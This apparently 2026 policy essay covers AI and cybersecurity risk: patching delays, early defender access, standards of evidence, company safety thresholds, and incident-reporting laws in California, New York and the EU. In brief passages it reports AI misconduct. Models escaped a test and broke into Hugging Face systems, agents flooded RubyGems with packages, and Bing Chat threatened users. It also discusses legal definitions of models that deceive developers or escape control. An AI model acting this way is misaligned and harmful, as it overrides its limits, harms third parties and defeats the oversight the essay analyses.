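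Recent figures on speed are discouraging. The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations for its 2026 report on data breaches. In 2025 they fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion repair records for that work, and Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Qualys's account of the data, describes defenders as running harder than ever and still falling behind. Qualys sells tools for this problem, but other data point the same way. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days for exploited flaws and 107 for others. (The medians of 43 and 87 days come from different data, so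 they aren't evidence that patching slowed further.)

Meanwhile, attackers have become faster. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites an estimate that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to under seven days in 2025. VulnCheck's median is much longer, at 80 days, partly because it includes old flaws. The table shows how many organisations are still exposed when an attack begins, assuming they install patches at a steady rate.

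| Median time to install a repair | Still exposed after 7 days | Still exposed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 20% | 0.1% |
| 43 days | 89% | 62% |
| 87 days | 95% | 79% |

Halving the median time to install repairs from 87 days to 43 barely helps against an attacker who strikes within a week. Organisations would have to install repairs within days, and many would probably need to let software update itself.

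A repair can't prevent attacks that come before it. In October 2026 a company detected an attempt to exploit new flaws in PHP four days before the repair came out. Open-source developers often keep a flaw secret while they work on it, but the secrecy may no longer protect anyone for long. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw after he told them only roughly what it was about.

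### Who gets the tools first, and who can't use them

One remedy, which Bernardi and colleagues suggested in 2024, is to give defenders the best AI systems early so they can repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. This is possible because widely available AI tends to lag behind the best systems. Poireault puts the lag at four to seven months for models that anyone can download.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives defenders this kind of early access, tests the idea. After seven months it had produced 37,966 findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, examined the 7,349 on Anthropic's public list and was left with 5,276 flaws after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports. Developers had publicly fixed 217 of them, or 4%. Some repairs may be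 missing from the list, but if the head start is only four to seven months, defenders spent most of it finding flaws they haven't yet fixed.

Anthropic attributes the delay to a shortage of people who can check the findings. It has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to developers who asked for them, leaving the checking to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the program cURL, received 45 reports from Glasswing and found that 19 of the 34 he analysed weren't vulnerabilities. AI has made flaws easy to find, but until they are also easy to check and repair, more discoveries may mostly add to the backlog.

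Organisations that can't afford a security team may become less safe even when defences improve on average. Suppose AI lets large banks cut their break-ins from 40 a year to 20, but some of the thwarted criminals turn to small clinics, where break-ins rise from 40 to 55. The total falls from 80 to 75, but the clinics are in more danger. Giving only large companies early access to the AI can widen this gap.

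Defensive AI has flaws of its own. Google counted more than 1,500 newly disclosed flaws in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, though it could confirm attacks using only a handful of them.

### Adapting while the capability spreads

Installing repairs is an example of what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation, since it reduces harm without changing the AI. They argue that society will need more adaptation because controlling AI itself gets harder over time. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more people can build a dangerous model, and some will leave out the safeguards. Restrictions also block good uses. For example, leaving virology out of a model so that it can't help terrorists also prevents it from helping medical students study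 the subject.

Adaptation can avoid harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. Each of these lowers a different part of the expected-harm formula.

| Measure | What it lowers | Attack on a power grid | Faked videos before an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | Number of attempts (N) | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers | Criminal penalties; checks that each account belongs to a person |
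| Defending | Chance of success (P) | AI that finds and repairs flaws; shared warnings | Records of where a video came from; detection tools |
| Remedying | Harm per success (h) | Backup power for hospitals; rehearsed repairs | An open investigation; in extreme cases, a new vote |

Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the harm per success, so several modest measures can reduce it as much as one very effective measure. In the earlier example of attacks on payment systems, AI raised the expected harm from $20 million a year to $45 million. Cutting each of the three factors by 24% would bring it back to about $20 million. A measure that affected only one factor would have to cut it by 56%.

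Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out, and measuring whether they worked. They call a society resilient if it can sustain this cycle. Adaptation can take a long time. For example, governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

Later work has tried to measure resilience. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how well a society could cope with shocks from advanced AI, and notes a tension between preserving existing institutions and changing them. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends this to companies that sell AI agents. It argues that a company adds to society's vulnerability simply by spreading its product widely, and that agents which seem safe in separate tests may behave unpredictably when they interact.

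These are still frameworks more than results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. An analyst who counts a planned protection as if it already worked will therefore make society look safer than it is.

### The trouble with a single total

Once an analyst has estimates of dangers and protections, it is tempting to add them up. In the 2025 forecasting survey, the median yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on a test. Taken at face value, the rise of 1.2 percentage points means

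0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 expected deaths a year.

About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, so a 0.1% fall would, on paper, offset 1,200 deaths from a new danger. Nobody has yet shown that driverless cars can prevent 80% of road deaths, but if they can, they could save 1,200 lives a year by taking over about 120 billion miles of American driving. That is more than 400 times the distance Waymo has driven in its history, and 4% of what Americans drive in a year.

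There is a good case for weighing the deaths AI may cause against the deaths it may prevent. A death on the road is as great a loss as a death in an epidemic, and a government that refuses to compare them may spend its money where it saves fewer people. Many people still reject this trade-off, for several reasons.

The survey's figure of 100,000 deaths per epidemic is only a minimum. If one in ten of these epidemics killed 10 million people and the rest killed 100,000, the expected number of extra deaths would be about 13,000 a year. If instead one in 100 killed a billion, it would be about 121,000 a year, nearly all of it from an event that has never happened. The total would then depend mostly on a guess about the worst case, however carefully anyone had measured road safety.

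The two risks also fall on different people. Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers in a few American cities gain from safer taxis, while an epidemic could kill people in countries that have no driverless cars and no say in how companies release AI. Adding the deaths together hides that one group would bear a risk for another group's benefit.

Engineers can study a crash and correct the software in every car, so mistakes on the road help to prevent later ones. But Bernardi and colleagues warn that other harms may become permanent if they go unchecked even for a short time. The epidemic deaths that average 1,200 a year would also come all at once. A yearly chance of 1.2% means one epidemic about every 83 years on average, with 100,000 deaths or more, and hospitals that can cope with a steady number of injured drivers may collapse under that.

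Perhaps the most practical objection is that new dangers and new protections seldom come from the same decision. Driverless cars don't need an AI model that can advise on viruses, so a government can welcome the cars and still restrict the model. The lives the cars save don't justify accepting the risk of an epidemic. A government has to trade protection against danger only when one capability brings both, as when the same knowledge of virology helps medical researchers and would-be attackers.

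### Three views of the balance

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, because companies, laws and habits change slowly even when the technology improves quickly. This would leave time to notice harms and respond, and they prefer building resilience to trying to stop capabilities from spreading. Some evidence so far supports their view. Insurers still pay mostly for familiar crimes such as fraud and ransomware, and although disclosures of security flaws doubled in 2026, attackers used very few of those flaws. But slow change also hampers defenders, because a criminal gang can adopt a new tool in an afternoon while a typical organisation takes weeks to install a fix. Gradual adaptation also works only when each harm is small enough for society to learn from it.

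Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that assumption in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that society normally makes a technology safe by learning from its failures, but that nobody would survive a failure with AI far more capable than people. The broader view that catastrophic risk is growing faster than defences doesn't depend on such capable AI. Attackers are exploiting vulnerabilities faster than before, and patches are taking longer. AI also matched the virologists about five years before most participants in the 2025 survey expected it to, so a government that had planned its defences around that forecast would be too late.

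Nobody has measured the growth of dangers and defences in the same units. If new capabilities raise a risk by 40% a year and better defences cut it by 20%, the risk grows by 12% a year and doubles in about six years. If defences cut it by 30%, the risk shrinks slightly. Defences can also improve suddenly, as happened when the time needed for software proofs fell from years to weeks.

A third group avoids a general verdict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for shifting the balance between attack and defence towards safety in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and deepfakes, treating each field separately and often building AI for defence. The best argument for this approach is that the mechanisms differ between fields.

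| Field | What helps protection | What helps danger | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road safety | Nobody is trying to defeat the software; one repair can reach every car | One fault can reach every car too | Far fewer injury crashes per mile where Waymo operates |
| Software | Makers can remove a flaw for good | Users install repairs slowly; attackers need only one way in | More incidents by October 2026, but an unclear change in total harm |
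| Biology | Materials and practical skills are hard to obtain; suppliers can screen DNA orders | A virus spreads by itself; vaccines take time | Trials and forecasts, with no AI-enabled epidemic to count |

Assessing each field separately fits the present evidence best, since Waymo's safety record on the road is not evidence about the risks from viruses. But companies release general-purpose models that work across fields, so someone still has to make a decision about each model as a whole. Separate assessments can also understate a grave danger in one field by listing it alongside improvements in several others.

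It doesn't refute the other views either. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about fraud while the pessimists are right about biology. The disagreement about software can be tested fairly simply. If organisations start to install repairs faster than attackers can use the flaws, even as AI models improve, that would support the expectation that society can absorb the harm. If organisations keep falling further behind attackers despite early access and automated repairs, that would be strong evidence against it.

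## Deciding when the evidence is enough

The dispute about software may take years to settle, and governments, companies and insurers have to make decisions in the meantime. They might conclude that AI has made a danger worse when it hasn't, and pay for protection nobody needed, or they might miss a real change and suffer harm they could have prevented. Demanding more evidence makes the first error rarer and the second more common, so the right standard of proof depends on how bad each error would be.

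Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would avert $20 billion of harm if the danger is real. If p is the probability that it is real, the safeguard is worth having when

p × $20 billion > $1 billion

which means when p is above 5%. A government that acts at 10% will waste its $1 billion nine times out of ten. But over ten such cases it spends $10 billion and averts $20 billion on average.

This 5% is unrelated to the 5% limit that researchers use for statistical significance. Even when a study's result is far from significant, the danger can still be much more likely than one in 20.

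The standard also changes with the action, as these invented figures show.

| Action | Cost | Harm averted if the danger is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning hospitals to install a repair | $10 million | $2 billion | 0.5% |
| The safeguard above | $1 billion | $20 billion | 5% |
| The same safeguard, if it works half as well | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| Restricting access to the strongest AI models for a year | $12 billion | $20 billion | 60% |

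Any estimate of a restriction's harm has to include the good that people would have done with the models, such as repairing software flaws. The decision also depends on who pays. If a company pays the whole $1 billion for the safeguard but would lose only $2 billion of the $20 billion itself, through lawsuits and lost customers, it will want to be 50% sure before buying it, while the public would want the safeguard at 5%.

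Waiting for better evidence is sometimes the best choice. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if a danger is real. A six-month trial costing $10 million would settle whether the danger is real, but if it is, $2 billion of the harm would occur during the trial. If the danger has a 10% chance of being real, buying the safeguard now gains $1 billion on average, while running the trial first gains about $1.7 billion. Buying now becomes the better choice when the probability is above about 33%. If $15 billion of the harm would occur during the trial, that threshold falls to about 6%.

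The arithmetic helps much less with the largest catastrophes. If the possible harm is $20 trillion, the $1 billion safeguard is worth its cost at a probability of 0.005%, but nobody can tell whether the real probability is 0.005% or 0.0005%. An analyst can then only say which guess the decision depends on and look for protections that would be worth having under most guesses.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

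Many policymakers want strong evidence before they regulate AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. In 2024 several members of the US Congress opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal policy", and called for research on AI's marginal risk in each area.

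There is a good case for this position. If a search engine gives a criminal the same help as a chatbot, restricting the chatbot protects nobody, and only a study of marginal risk would reveal that. Governments that write a rule too early may also lock in the wrong protection, and the rule's costs begin at once whether or not the danger exists.

Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence delays action and keeps the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company corrected the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from recording dangers. If no law makes companies collect evidence of harm, a shortage of it is only weak evidence that there is little harm.

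A good record can also mislead, just as years without a rare catastrophe can mislead people about its risk. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite those flights as one reason engineers neglected the warnings.

Their historical argument is weaker. They note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries demanded more evidence in order to delay regulation. But the dangers they list (tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change) all turned out to be real, so these cases can't show how often a demand for evidence has prevented a useless rule. They also point out that Bommasani's article didn't disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to technology companies. Those ties are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

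Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive regulation, but they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because registers, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. In February 2025, they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of 15 such process measures and the United States had fully adopted one.

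Developers may object that this paperwork is a burden and will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts, and that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded people. Their answer is mostly right, although a rise in incidents that comes only from better reporting could also persuade people.

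The two sides agree more than they seem to. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that Bommasani's group also favours incident reporting and monitoring, though it gives regulators no definite role. In 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed another AI safety law, SB 53, which consists mostly of duties to publish and report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

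The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns policymakers about both acting too early and waiting too long, but it makes no specific policy recommendations, so it leaves them to judge which error would be worse. It does describe some practical approaches. According to a statement about the report carried by AAP, these include tests of models, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, though quantitative benchmarks are still few. In an if-then commitment, a company or government announces beforehand what it will do if certain evidence appears. People can agree on such a commitment even if they disagree about whether the danger will ever arise.

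### Triggers fixed in advance

Test results often arrive when a company has a finished model and wants to sell it, which is a bad time to decide how much danger is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that established risk management avoids this by setting criteria for what is acceptable before anyone analyses the risk. AI companies try to do the same in their safety frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that of 12 frameworks METR compared, nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

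| Company and date of wording | What sets off stronger protection |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High", April 2025 | The model can attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, or can find and exploit important flaws automatically |
| OpenAI, "Critical", April 2025 | The model can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
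| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No cyber threshold |

OpenAI's triggers depend on what the model can do, while Google's depends on the harm that would follow, so a model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google's. Nobody outside Google could be sure whether it had crossed Google's, since Google doesn't define "severe scale" with a number and companies often rely on private tests. For outsiders to check it, a trigger would need to specify the test, the score and the action that follows.

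Laws now contain thresholds too. California's applies to "catastrophic risk", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's most advanced models will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

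- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a different threshold, of 100 deaths or $1 billion, which appears in older summaries such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) uses California's definition almost word for word, and adds that a fall in share value doesn't count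 as damage. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The definition determines which dangers large developers must assess and what they must publish and report, but neither law forbids a model that crosses its threshold. The definition gives no probability, so one company may consider a 1% chance "material" while another ignores it.

Both laws do choose a baseline. They exclude the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A company can use this exception by pointing to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not by pointing to a competitor's chatbot.

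#### Harm that arrives in small pieces

Suppose scammers use an AI model to take $1,000 each from 2 million people in a year. The victims lose $2 billion in total, twice the legal threshold of $1 billion, but each incident is far below it. If chatbots caused suicides, those deaths would also be separate incidents.

These cases also fall outside the three kinds of conduct, so counting yearly totals wouldn't by itself bring them under the laws. A scam that people run with a chatbot's help has human oversight, and so does a billion-dollar theft by hackers who direct their AI tools themselves. The laws also don't define where one incident ends. If an AI agent uses one flaw to steal $300,000 from each of 5,000 companies, the total is $1.5 billion, and lawyers could argue over whether that was one incident or 5,000.

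It makes sense to keep the single-incident rule for companies, because a developer can usually find out whether its model was involved in one disaster, while a yearly total is hard to interpret without an estimate of the losses that would have occurred without AI. But governments need another trigger for harm that builds up slowly. For example, a government could promise to review its fraud protections if average losses in the same yearly survey rise by 25% within two years. This trigger wouldn't depend on estimates of cybercrime's worldwide cost, which are uncertain.

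### Incident reports

Under SB 53, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Three require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

These definitions miss some of the most informative events. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and its companion article on California conclude that SB 53 will often not cover a case like this, or even the theft of a model by a foreign state.

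When an incident qualifies, the developer has to report only its date, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to report how much people used the model, so an analyst can't calculate an incident rate from these reports. The public will see only a yearly summary, due from 2027.

The European Union's AI Act has a wider duty but defines "serious incidents" awkwardly. The term includes deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. LawAI explains that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts.

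OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU. It didn't report an earlier incident, in which its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, and it hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal. Someone who relied on the EU's files might therefore have learned of only one of these incidents, although newspapers had covered all three.

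| Place | Deadline for reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | "Without undue delay" | In force, with an unclear scope |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force, with wider duties proposed |
| New York | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Begins 1 January 2027; first public summary in 2028 |
| Illinois | Part of a law modelled on California's and New York's | Begins 1 January 2027; independent audits from 2028 |

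Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives the Illinois dates. Illinois, like New York, caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. New York counts a developer as large if its yearly revenue is above $500 million, and the maximum fine is 0.2% of that amount, so a fine alone may not persuade a company to report something embarrassing.

California is likely to change its rules first. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). On 18 November he published recommendations for wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and a power to order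 the emergency shutdown of a model. According to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026), the state would also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

Casper and colleagues distinguish process regulation from substantive regulation. Wider reporting is process regulation, and the incidents of 2026 are ample evidence for it. A cap on AI research is substantive and could impose a heavy burden, so it needs a stronger case. The shutdown power falls somewhere between the two, because it imposes little burden until somebody uses it.

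LawAI recommends that companies report events anyone can recognise, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not harm follows. It also recommends including near misses and letting the state investigate. These changes would give analysts much better data on the steps that come before a disaster. They would also sharply increase the number of reports, so the state should continue the old count alongside the new one.

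A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists the Californian, New York and Illinois laws among those affected. If the federal duties were equally strict, analysts would gain a single national set of reports. But according to the post, a court might strike down the federal transparency duties and leave the ban on state rules in place. Analysts could then have less information than they have now.

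### Writing a verdict that others can check

Almost no evidence could refute a statement such as "AI is making cyberattacks worse", because it doesn't specify how much worse, since when, or by what measure. An analyst can avoid this problem by writing down six things before the data arrive. The table shows what an analyst might have written for one claim in December 2026.

| Part of the verdict | Entry |
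|---|---|
| Claim | Severe cyber incidents at companies will be at least 25% more frequent in the first half of 2027 than a year earlier, mostly because of AI progress in between |
| Baseline | For the rise: January to June 2026. For AI's part: the first half of 2027 as it would have been with the AI models of early 2026 |
| Indicators | (1) Severe incidents at a fixed group of six response firms, counting each incident once. "Severe" means that it stops the company's main business for a day or costs over $1 million. (2) The share of any increase that began with a newly disclosed flaw, where AI should help attackers most |
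| Result that would change the author's mind | A rise below 25%, or a rise that comes mostly from attackers using passwords they bought. If the rise is below 10%, the author also withdraws any advice to pay for extra protection |
| Probability | 60% that incidents rise by at least 25%; if they do, 60% that AI is the main reason; so 36% for the whole claim |
| Review date | 30 September 2027, when most late reports should be in |

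The probabilities are judgements. In the Reuters survey of October 2026, the median firm had 41% more incidents than a year earlier, but Rapid7 saw no rise in severe incidents, so a second analyst could reasonably give a probability of 40% where the first gave 60%. The two analysts could find where they disagree by splitting the claim in two.

The author should also check beforehand that the indicators are precise enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If the six firms handled 400 severe incidents in the first half of 2026 and 500 a year later, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.10 to 1.43 if the incidents were independent. If they usually came in batches of four from the same campaign, the interval would run from about 0.96 to 1.63, and the firms couldn't rule out chance. The firms should therefore also report the number of separate campaigns.

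The second indicator is weaker because attackers might turn to new flaws for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI might also help attackers who start with a bought password. The author could test this indicator by checking whether the two kinds of incident rose and fell together in 2024 and 2025. If they didn't, the 60% for AI's part should probably be lower.

The relevant probability depends on the decision. Suppose a rise of this size would cause the $20 billion of harm in the earlier examples, and a government is considering a $1 billion programme to install software repairs automatically. The repairs stop attackers whether or not AI helped them, so the relevant probability is 60%. That is far above the 5% needed to justify the programme, and above the 33% at which waiting for a trial stops being worthwhile.

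Restricting access to the strongest AI models would help only if AI caused the rise. The probability of that is 36%, below the 60% needed to justify the restriction. The government should start the repairs now and pay for better evidence on AI's role before deciding whether to restrict access.

One verdict can't show whether an analyst's probabilities are any good, since a claim with a 36% chance of being true will often turn out to be true. Judging the probabilities takes a record of many verdicts, as it does with forecasts of rare events.
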